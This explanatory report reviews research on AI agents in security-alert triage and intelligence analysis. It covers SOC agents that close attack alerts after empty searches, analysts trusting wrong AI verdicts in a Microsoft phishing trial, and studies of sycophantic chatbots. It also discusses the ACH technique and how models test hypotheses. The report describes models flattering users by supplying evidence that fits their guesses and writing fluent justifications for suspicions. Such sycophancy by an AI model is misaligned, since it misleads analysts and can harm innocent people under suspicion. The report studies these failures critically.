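AI triage shrinks the queue from 100,000 alerts to about 27,000, but the 20 analysts can still check only 960 of them. The agent's notes add an average of 5.7 facts per case that were not in the original alert. If those notes cut a check from ten minutes to two, the analysts could get through 4,800 alerts, still less than a fifth of the queue. Real threats also remain rare after triage, at about one alert in 28. In the baggage experiment, people still made errors on 16% of the targets when one bag in ten contained one.

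Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found that standard designs did much worse. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network, including an attack, and gave 1,247 alerts to five kinds of agent. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so newer models may well do better. Each agent could search the logs before closing an alert or passing it to a person. Of the 225 alerts that came from the attack, the best agent closed 40.4% and the worst 70.2%.

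Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One common design, which chooses each search based on the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched for the wrong address or hour. The agents tended to close the alert because of an empty result, without checking whether they had searched enough.

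Across the study's five designs, the agents found no records and closed the alert in 18.8% of their investigations of attacks and 18.3% of their investigations of harmless alerts. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so finding no records was almost no evidence of whether an alert was an attack. Closing these alerts was still right 937 times and wrong 211 times, because most alerts were harmless.

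Agents made more errors when asked to review their own decisions. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before passing it on, although a closed alert may never be looked at again.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent must commit to a conclusion, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. A lack of results is not enough evidence for the third agent to close an alert. On the same alerts, this system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and raised only 12 false alarms. If 1% of alerts were attacks, these error rates would mean that about 45% of the alerts it flagged were real attacks, a far higher share than for the Amazon agent.

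However, this test was probably too easy. Two alert rules, both about error messages from a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. That is better than the new system did, though nobody could have known it in advance. The new system missed four of the five attack alerts that didn't come from web scanning. It did better on a second recording with more varied attacks, where it missed one of 20 and raised two false alarms, but the numbers are small and come from the same family of test data.

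### Who notices a miss?

People who run these centres have begun to worry more about missed attacks. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most welcomed language models for reports and summaries, but a majority did not want them to make core security decisions. Their main fear was that staff would rely on a model that had wrongly judged an attack harmless. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

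Most of the practitioners interviewed thought the models should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. False alarms also persist. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because it had no information that they were routine. The interviews record opinions, many about uses the speakers had imagined but not yet tried, so they are evidence of what practitioners fear, not of how often models miss attacks.

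The obvious safeguard is to have people review everything that the software flags, but reviewers make mistakes too. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, put this into a mathematical model. It is a simulation with illustrative numbers, not a field study. Its detectors flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a share r of the flagged alerts, chosen at random, and keep 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. The system acts automatically on the rest, for example by locking an account. This gives:

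share of attacks acted on = 98.4% × (0.9r + 1 − r)

share of harmless events acted on = 14.3% × (0.05r + 1 − r)

With 10,000 events, of which 200 are attacks, the results are as follows.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 194 (97.1%) | about 1,235 (12.6%) | 14% |
| 100% | 177 (88.5%) | about 70 (0.7%) | 72% |

Full review removes about 1,165 false alarms but loses 17 real attacks, because each analyst dismisses one real alert in ten. By these numbers, full review is worthwhile unless a missed attack is at least about 70 times as bad as a wrongly locked account. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing some alerts is better than reviewing none or all of them.

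That conclusion depends on what happens to the alerts that nobody reviews. One of the analysts whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought automatic action was acceptable because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. A security service can't arrest people automatically and undo the harm the next day. If it ignores unreviewed alerts instead, the model's conclusion reverses, and more review is always better. The service would act on only about 11% of attacks with 12% of alerts reviewed, and on 88.5% with all of them reviewed, even though reviewers would still discard a tenth of the real threats that reach them.

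The 90% figure may also be too high. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from their own systems. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but seldom gave a correct reason. If analysts cannot explain why they closed an alert, a colleague has little to check, and a model trained on their decisions can learn only from the verdicts.

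Someone also has to check the alerts that the software closes. At a base rate of 1%, the Amazon agent would close about 72,700 of 100,000 alerts, and 29 of those, or one in 2,500, would be attacks. A reviewer who sampled 1,000 closed alerts would probably find no attacks, and the prevalence effect suggests that she might overlook one that was there. Some researchers have tried inserting known targets into the stream so that searchers see them more often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) examines whether this reduces the effect, which has persisted despite many other remedies. In breast cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not help screeners catch more cancers than screening each scan twice. Inserted cases would still let a service measure how many planted threats its own reviewers miss, which it cannot otherwise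 learn quickly.

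## How does a suggestion from an AI system change an analyst's judgment?

An AI system's verdict can cause an analyst to miss something she would otherwise have noticed. In a Microsoft trial, professional analysts missed 46% of the attacks that an AI agent had wrongly cleared, while analysts working without the agent missed 17% of them. Wrong warnings did less measurable harm, but the analysts spent only about two minutes on each email. An investigation, by contrast, can last for weeks, long enough for an analyst to build a file around an AI-generated hypothesis.

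Several human tendencies affect how an analyst responds to an AI system's suggestion. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first estimate one hears. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and weigh evidence in favour of a hypothesis one already holds. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. Language models add sycophancy, a tendency to give answers that fit what the user seems to believe.

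### How a hypothesis can confirm itself

Suppose a system that searches old records proposes that a man called Keller is planning to attack a power station, and the true probability is 1%. The analyst had no view of Keller before, and now she needs a reason to drop him. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for senior officials, whose sense of a threat may stay high after an AI-based report of an imminent attack, even if analysts later judge the risk to be lower.

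She then asks the system for evidence that Keller is planning an attack. Most people test an idea this way, by looking for what they would expect to find if it were true. The system searches 2,000 records and returns five, which show that Keller bought bolt cutters, photographed a substation, complained about his electricity bill, rented a van and deleted a social media account. It leaves out his contract to repair fences for the power company because she did not ask for innocent explanations. If she asks how the five records fit a planned attack, a language model will usually write a fluent explanation, and that goes into the file too.

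The file now seems to hold five pieces of corroboration. Their value as evidence depends on how often the same request would produce five such records about a harmless man. Suppose it would do so for 95% of plotters and 80% of harmless men with records as long as Keller's. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and the probability that Keller is a plotter should rise from 1% to 1.2%. An analyst who treats the records as five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplies the odds by 243 and arrives at 71%.

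She could check this by making the same request about ten other men with similar jobs. If eight of the ten files look just as sinister, Keller's five records mean very little. The drawback is that she would have to search the records of ten people whom nobody suspects.

A supervisor who opens the file later will see the same judgment from the AI system and an experienced analyst. This is circular reporting, as in the Iraq case, because the system's suggestion prompted the analyst's judgment.

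### Does an agreeable model make people more certain?

Even a person who reasons perfectly can be misled in this way, as Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed mathematically. Their imaginary reasoner has seen some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, with that probability, and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and supplies new data from the real world, and over many exchanges her beliefs approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot supplies data of the kind she would expect if h* were true. She takes this for news about the world and applies Bayes' rule:

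p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The chatbot's data depend only on the analyst's guess, so they carry no information about the world. Her updated belief, averaged over all the hypotheses she might have picked, equals p(h | d₀), the belief she started with. But any one analyst keeps receiving data that fit her guess, so she grows increasingly certain of it.

Suppose 100 analysts assess the same man, who has a 10% probability of being a plotter. Ten tell the system they suspect him, and 90 tell it they think he is harmless. After enough exchanges, the ten are almost certain of his guilt and the 90 of his innocence. The analysts' average estimate is still 10%, and none of them has learned anything about him.

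Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a guessing game with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each person saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and the chatbot gave them another sequence. When the chatbot had no special instructions for choosing sequences, 5.9% of people found the rule and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. When it showed random even numbers and ignored their guesses, 29.5% found the rule and average confidence fell by 57 points. Someone who had guessed "numbers that go up by two" could keep that guess after seeing 8-10-12, but not after seeing a random set of even numbers.

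When the chatbot was instructed to contradict people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, a smaller share than among people shown random examples. This suggests that an unfiltered sample of Keller's records might help an analyst more than a list of points against the hypothesis. But the game was abstract, nothing was at stake, and people had no other source of evidence.

Sycophancy also affects how people judge their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were in the right, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The comparison model was set up to be the opposite of sycophantic, so the experiment does not show how an ordinary chatbot compares with no chatbot.

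Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made that comparison and found something more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and updating a probability. Each person said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, and others first talked to an AI model. The model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to the model than if they had decided alone. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse.

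A version instructed to be even more sycophantic reduced this benefit, but did not leave people further apart than if they had not chatted. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the model supplied useful facts along with the flattery, and that people who are used to flattery discount it. People who seldom used AI benefited less.

In the guessing game, the chatbot chose the evidence, and people could not tell what it had left out. In the decision tasks, the model had relevant information that did not depend on which way the person was leaning, and it mentioned some of it. An analyst who asks a model how power stations protect themselves is in a position like that of people in the decision tasks. When she asks it to find support for a suspicion in files she has not read, her position is much closer to that of people in the guessing game. She may not even know that she has something to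 discount, because the suspicion itself came from the system.

### The Microsoft trial

The most direct evidence about professionals comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). James Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent he tested. The agent judges whether emails that employees report are phishing, meaning attempts to trick the reader into revealing a password or opening a harmful file.

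Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each a queue of 25 real emails, five of them malicious. He divided the analysts at random into three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the emails that the agent had called malicious first, along with its verdicts and explanations.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts, and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

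The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. In each queue, he gave one malicious email a false "not malicious" verdict, with a plausible explanation like those the agent gives for harmless emails, and one harmless email a false "malicious" verdict. He told the aware group that "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time, which was true of their queues.

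| Agent's verdict | Control group's errors | Aware group's errors |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correctly | 18% | 12% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | 48% | 54% |
| "Not malicious", correctly | 35% | 14% |
| "Not malicious", wrongly | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Correct "not malicious" verdicts saved analysts from many false alarms, and wrong ones led them to miss attacks. About 26 of the 56 aware analysts missed the planted attack, compared with about 9 of the 52 in the control group.

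Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference, and Bono concluded that analysts do not accept the agent's warnings without question. Analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. But each analyst saw only one wrong warning, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 15 or 20 percentage points. Those emails were also hard to judge, since nearly half of the control group wrongly called them malicious. The result is weak evidence that analysts resist false alarms from an AI system.

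The verdict may not explain all of the gap on missed attacks either, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. The planted attack was the only malicious email among the last 20 the aware group saw, while one in five of the control group's emails was malicious throughout. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group without the verdicts, so its results could separate the two causes, but Bono does not report how often that group missed the planted attack.

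### Should anyone check the emails the agent clears?

Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, assuming that they review only the emails the agent flags, that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of emails are malicious. The gain falls to 3.1 times if 20% of emails are malicious, the agent catches 80% of them and 80% of its flags are right. In both cases, 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

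Bono concluded that analysts should not review emails that the agent classifies as harmless, because they usually agree with the agent and their time is better spent elsewhere. Microsoft's product already works this way. The risk is that malicious emails the agent misses will go uncaught, because no person reviews them.

The trial's figures allow a rough test of the recommendation. If 200 of 1,000 emails are malicious, and an agent flags 160 of those and 40 harmless ones, it clears the other 800, of which 40 are attacks. The last column uses Bono's average times per email. His table labels them as seconds, but they add up correctly only as minutes.

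| What happens to the 800 cleared emails | Attacks found, of 40 | False alarms | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts review them and see the verdict | about 22 | about 106 | about 24 hours |
| Analysts review them without the verdict | about 33 | about 266 | about 32 hours |

Analysts who see a wrong verdict still catch more than half of the attacks, so reviewing is useful. If nobody reviews the cleared emails, the agent and the analysts together catch about 70% of all attacks, against 79% for the control group. Bono reports that the loss was four points after adjusting for the analysts' experience and was not statistically significant. He therefore saw no reduction in protection, but a trial of this size cannot rule out a loss of several points.

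Finding each extra attack takes more than an hour of reviewing cleared emails, though, compared with about four minutes for each attack found in the flagged emails. For phishing, Bono's advice may well be sensible. If only 1% of cases were real, the same agent would miss two in every 1,000, and analysts would need about 30 hours of reviewing to find one of them. That would be a poor use of time if the missed case were a phishing email, but probably worthwhile if it were a planned murder.

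The table also makes it less clear that the analysts relied too much on the agent. Hiding the agent's verdicts would catch about 11 more attacks and cause about 160 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. In the trial, a caught attack earned four points and a correctly cleared email earned one, so trusting the agent was the better strategy. A miss does much more harm in a security service, so the same degree of trust would be a mistake there.

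These findings rest on 11 malicious emails, ten of which were the planted misses. The trial's author works for Microsoft, which benefits from the trial's main recommendation. The 46% miss rate is the result least convenient for Microsoft, and it is also one of the clearest.

### Soldiers and officials

Whether people follow a machine's advice depends partly on who they are. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Each person answered, received advice they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

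In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who knew the least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, changing an answer does not necessarily show automation bias, because the advice was often right.

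In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8% and 18%.

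Kahn and colleagues credit military education and familiarity with AI for the difference between the cadets and the public, though they cannot show that these caused it. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds and took part three years after the public. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. But the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so that figure probably includes many cases in which people kept an answer the advice supported.

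Officials who receive intelligence assessments may be warier still. In a study for GCHQ and Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, Hughes and colleagues spoke to 30 analysts and officials in interviews and focus groups, and ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented AI findings about election security. The officials examined these findings much more closely than they would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and thought its findings could justify further investigation but not high-stakes action. They also wanted corroboration from non-AI sources.

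Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that officials may be more careful than usual when they know researchers are watching. They also expected this caution to fade as people got used to AI, and the exercise took place in January 2024. The officials' demand for corroboration is a good safeguard only if the corroboration is independent. Some interviewees suggested using AI to corroborate sources, and in Keller's case a system could meet that demand with records it had selected itself.

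Over-reliance on AI is a disputed explanation for the February 2026 missile strike that killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review counted over-reliance among several preventable failures. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had earlier cited sources who blamed people instead. Palantir, which supplied the software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

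### Which remedies have researchers tested on people?

The simplest remedy is for analysts to record their own judgment before they see the AI system's. They cannot then anchor on it, and the service can later compare both judgments with the outcome. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this and followed wrong advice much less often than Microsoft's analysts, who saw the verdict first, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. Everyone in the aircraft experiments judged first, so those experiments cannot show whether the order made a difference.

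Having the analyst judge first also uses up much of the time the system was meant to save, so a service might reserve it for the most serious cases and a random sample of the rest. It does not work when the system proposes the hypothesis, because the analyst would not have opened Keller's file without the system's suggestion. The closest substitute works like a police line-up. A second analyst receives Keller's records mixed with those of several other men, without knowing which one the system named, and says whether any of the men deserves attention.

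Another remedy is to show evidence before a verdict. Two experiments tested parts of this. Microsoft's control group, which saw only the emails, missed far fewer of the planted attacks, and players of the guessing game did best with examples chosen without regard to their guesses. Neither experiment gave the same people the evidence first and the verdict afterwards, as a service would want to do. Adding an explanation to the verdict is not a substitute, since the planted misses came with plausible explanations and nearly half of the analysts accepted them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify the output themselves, while some explanations increase misplaced trust.

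There is less evidence on confidence figures. In the aircraft experiments, some people were told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested. The better description made members of the public only about two percentage points more likely to change an answer after AI advice. Cadets responded more, changing 8.5% of their answers after advice from the well-tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from the one still being tested. These were general descriptions rather than confidence figures, and the advice was no more accurate when the description was better.

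Microsoft's aware analysts had accurate figures for the agent as a whole, but no group saw the verdicts without the figures, so the trial cannot show whether the figures helped. A general figure is also of limited use, because if every cleared email has the same 95% chance of being harmless, the analyst can't tell which one to check again. If the agent instead gave one of 20 emails a 30% chance of being malicious and the rest about 4% each, the average would still be about 5%, but she would know which to check first.

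*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes a display of this kind for security operations centres. It would show a calibrated probability for each alert and recommend escalating any alert whose probability is above the cost threshold given earlier, which is about 9% if a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm. In the paper's simulation, the total cost was much lower with this display than with uncalibrated scores.

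The simulation included no human analysts. It assumed that people who saw the uncalibrated scores would pass on only alerts above 70%, and that people who saw the new display would always follow its recommendation. Most of the improvement may therefore come from using a threshold of 9% instead of 70%, which would catch more attacks with almost any scores. Chowdhury and Tanvir have outlined a study with human analysts, who might ignore a recommendation to investigate something with a 9% chance of being real, or might follow every recommendation without checking the alert.

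## Do structured analytic techniques help analysts and models test their hypotheses?

In controlled tests, analysts who used the best-known structured technique judged hypotheses no more accurately than analysts who used their own methods. When AI models used a set of such techniques, judges liked some models' hypotheses more and others' less. Parts of the techniques are still sound, especially asking how well each fact fits the innocent explanation.

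A structured analytic technique is a fixed written procedure meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, and other US specialists introduced such techniques as optional aids. After the intelligence failures over September 11 and Iraq, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use them, and Britain made similar reforms. Heuer's best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which appears in the US government's and the British defence ministry's handbooks for analysts. It is meant to counter confirmation bias by making the analyst judge several explanations side by side.

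### How the method works

Take Keller again, the invented man whom a system suspected of planning to attack a power station. An analyst using ACH first lists every hypothesis she can think of, then the relevant evidence. She draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Working across one row at a time, she rates how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). Suppose this time somebody has searched all of Keller's records, including those that might clear him.

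| Evidence | He plans an attack | He plans to steal copper | He is doing his job |
|---|---|---|---|
| He bought bolt cutters | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| He rented a van | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| He photographed the transformers | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| He has a contract to repair the fence | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Sum of the negative ratings | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The bolt cutters fit all three hypotheses equally well, so they cannot help the analyst choose between them, and she strikes out their row. They would look sinister in a file about a suspected attack, but not once she has to ask whether a fence repairer would buy them too.

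She then adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the hypothesis with the fewest as the most likely, which here is the attack. Next she checks how much the result depends on a few critical items. If the photographs turned out to show the fence rather than the transformers, they would fit every hypothesis, and all three would tie at −1. Finally she reports how the hypotheses compare and lists future events that would support or undermine her conclusion.

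### Where it departs from Bayes' rule

To compare this ranking with Bayes' rule, the ratings have to become probabilities. Let +2 mean that 90% of people for whom the hypothesis is true would have such a record, +1 mean 70%, 0 mean 50%, −1 mean 30% and −2 mean 10%. If the four records are independent once the hypothesis is given, then for each hypothesis h:

P(h | evidence) ∝ P(h) × P(record 1 | h) × P(record 2 | h) × P(record 3 | h) × P(record 4 | h)

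The bolt cutters multiply every column by 0.7, so they change nothing once the three results are scaled to add up to 100%. ACH and Bayes' rule treat this evidence the same way.

| | He plans an attack | He plans to steal copper | He is doing his job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of all four records | 13.2% | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Result if the hypotheses start out equally likely | 57% | 19% | 24% |
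| Base rate | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Result from the base rates | 2.3% | 3.1% | 94.6% |

When the three hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule also ranks the attack first. With realistic base rates, the attack is the least likely of the three, even though the evidence more than doubles its probability. ACH has no step for entering a base rate, so in effect it treats a terrorist plot and ordinary work as equally common. A 2.3% chance of an attack may still justify a quick check, but readers will think an attack is much more likely than that if the analyst reports it as the leading hypothesis.

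ACH also ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. Hypothesis A has the ratings +2, +2, +2, +2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B first because B's negative ratings total −1 and A's total −2. But under the conversion used for Keller, the evidence is 2.5 times as probable if A is true as if B is true.

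Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a general law but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but hardly any single fact could refute the claim that Keller is planning an attack.

The rule favours hypotheses that nothing can contradict. An analyst might reason that a plotter would want a fence contract as cover, and change the contract's rating from −1 to 0. The attack hypothesis would then have no negative ratings. The Iraq analysts reasoned similarly when they called the rockets a cover story, and entering that reasoning in a matrix would not have corrected it.

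The coarse scale is another weakness. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five facts count mildly against A and that three facts count more strongly against B. All three give A a score of −5. They differ only in how readily they use the −2 rating, so their scores for B are −6, −5 and −3. One analyst therefore ranks A first, one finds a tie and one ranks B first.

### What happened when analysts used it

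The most careful test of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) involved 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had about 14 months' experience on average. Two papers report on this test, so they are not independent evidence. Mandel and colleagues examined the analysts' probabilities, and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined their written working.

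The researchers randomly assigned half of the analysts to a half-day of ACH training and told them to use the method. The other half worked as they liked and received no training until afterwards. All the analysts got the same puzzle, in which a government has captured a man in a fictional region with four tribes, and they had to say which tribe he probably belonged to. They were given each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he speaks, and how common each fact is in each tribe.

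The correct answer is Conda, with a probability of 46% if the 12 facts are independent within each tribe. From the puzzle's figures, the table adds the result of Bayes' rule when the analyst ignores the tribes' sizes, and an ACH score that gives −2 to any fact with a probability of 10%, −1 to any fact at 25%, and no negative mark to the rest.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if tribe sizes are ignored | ACH score |
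|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% | −7 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% | −7 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% | −7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% | −7 |

An analyst who weighed the evidence correctly but ignored the base rates would choose Acanda, the least likely tribe. An analyst who applied ACH with these ratings would find all four tribes tied. If she then removed the two facts that count against every tribe, Conda and Dengo would tie for first.

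In the experiment, 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose Conda, compared with 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer. Only 3 of the ACH group used the tribes' sizes, whereas 13 of the 25 untrained analysts did. As the calculation would suggest, ties were common in the ACH group, where 20 analysts ranked at least two tribes equal.

ACH did improve some intermediate steps. Of the 25 trained analysts, 23 considered all 12 facts, against 17 in the untrained group, and 20 took account of which facts distinguished between the tribes, against 8. Their ratings of how useful each fact was also matched the true values much better. But the analysts who rated the facts best were more accurate about the tribe only in the untrained group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH makes people compare hypotheses one fact at a time, then gives them a poor rule for combining the facts.

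The analysts also gave probabilities for the four tribes, which should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the ACH group. The average error per tribe was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, compared with 33 for random numbers. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not prove that ACH makes analysts worse, but it does make a large benefit on this kind of task unlikely. Averaging and rescaling the analysts' numbers afterwards reduced the errors substantially.

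Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH as taught and counted just the inconsistent evidence. Another 19 counted evidence on both sides, which is arguably more sensible. The result therefore describes ACH as people use it after half a day of training. One could argue that nobody has tested the method as taught, although following it strictly would have produced more ties.

Other tests found similar results, with one partial exception. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) criticized most research on this bias for using abstract tasks with only a few items of evidence. The same team later published results from 24 people. According to Dhami and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias in the participants without analytic experience but not in the experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. In another experiment, the version of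 ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British analysts had no significant effect on confirmation bias.

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* also reported no support for the claim that ACH improves probability judgments. People who used ACH gave weight to a fact without properly considering how probable it was under the other hypotheses, a mistake called "pseudo-diagnostic" weighting that the matrix is meant to prevent.

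A 2017 review by the intelligence scholar Stephen Coulthart judged analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) effective and the evidence for it highly credible. Mandel and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted because the earlier studies were small, often lacked a proper control group and seldom measured accuracy.

### Is the record worth keeping anyway?

Defenders of ACH reply that it has uses besides picking the right answer. The matrix is a record that a supervisor can audit, and Heuer argued that it helps colleagues see exactly where they disagree and makes the argument less personal. Defenders could also object that real intelligence problems do not come with four ready-made hypotheses and exact percentages.

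The experiment offers some support for the point about auditing. In the ACH group, 9 of the 25 final conclusions did not match the analyst's own matrix, and a supervisor with the matrix could have found all 9 mismatches. But 20 of the 25 untrained analysts made a table or list without being told to, and where the researchers could check, their conclusions always matched their working. A service can evidently get a written record without the ACH scoring rule.

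The evidence on discussion among colleagues is limited. Dhami and colleagues describe one study of nine groups of three students, all of whom used a shared version of ACH. The groups still favoured the hypothesis that the early evidence supported, and more strongly when their members started with similar views. Because no group worked without ACH, the study cannot show whether the method helped, but it does suggest that a service should choose reviewers who doubt the hypothesis.

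On realism, Mandel and Dhami reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should work on a hard one. This is a fair answer about weighing evidence, but it doesn't cover ACH's first step, coming up with the hypotheses. The experiment gave participants all the hypotheses, but thinking of a missing one may be the most valuable thing an analyst does. In Keller's case, somebody has to think of fence repairs to add the third column, and then look for a contract to add the fourth row. None of these trials measured whether ACH makes either step more likely.

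The sensible course is to keep the matrix and replace the scoring. The analyst would start with a base rate for each hypothesis, estimate how probable each piece of evidence is if that hypothesis is true, and multiply these numbers together. The British defence handbook already has analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, but they then add the scores. The probabilities would still be guesses, but a colleague can dispute an estimate of 70% more easily than a score of +1.

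### Do models try to refute their own hypotheses?

A language model could quickly fill in a matrix with evidence in the rows and hypotheses in the columns, which would remove the tedium that makes people skip steps. It could also add a row for an invented record, so every row needs a link to a document that somebody can open. The matrix is then useful only if the model searches for evidence that could disprove the hypothesis it rates most likely.

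*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested 12 models on a variant of the 2-4-6 guessing game. In each of 100 games, the model saw three items, such as a bat, a seabird called a skimmer and a tarsier, and had to find the hidden category. On each of up to 20 turns, it could propose three more items and learn whether they fitted. The true category was always broader than the examples suggested. A model that suspected "vertebrates" when the answer was "animals" had to test something outside its guess, such as three insects, to discover that the guess was too narrow.

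Across the 12 models, those that mostly sought confirmation did much worse. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category in 75% of games, and the expected answer was "yes" in only 27% of its tests. For the models without extended reasoning, that share was 66% to 82%, and none of them found the category in more than 41% of games. Extended reasoning did not guarantee success, since the small model GPT-5-Nano found the category in only 12% of games. Stronger models have appeared since, so the 75% is probably out of date.

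Seeking confirmation can be a sound way to test a hypothesis. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that looking for what a hypothesis predicts can refute it, if the prediction might fail. "Keller is planning an attack" predicts that he has visited the power station outside his working hours. If his phone was never there at those times, that counts against the hypothesis. The earlier search of his 2,000 records could hardly have produced evidence against it.

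Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tried to change how models test their guesses by giving them instructions that psychologists had developed for people. They used a number version of the game and 11 models, some of which were the same model with reasoning mode on or off. One instruction was to pick a property of the last example and give the next example the opposite property. The other was to look for two rules at once, one for the examples that fit and one for everything else.

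These instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% for the six models that reasoned before answering. For the five that answered directly, the average rose from about 19% to 25% with the first instruction but fell to about 13% with the second. One of them, Qwen3-32B, dropped from 33% to 10%. A weaker model may be unable to keep track of two rules while working out either of them.

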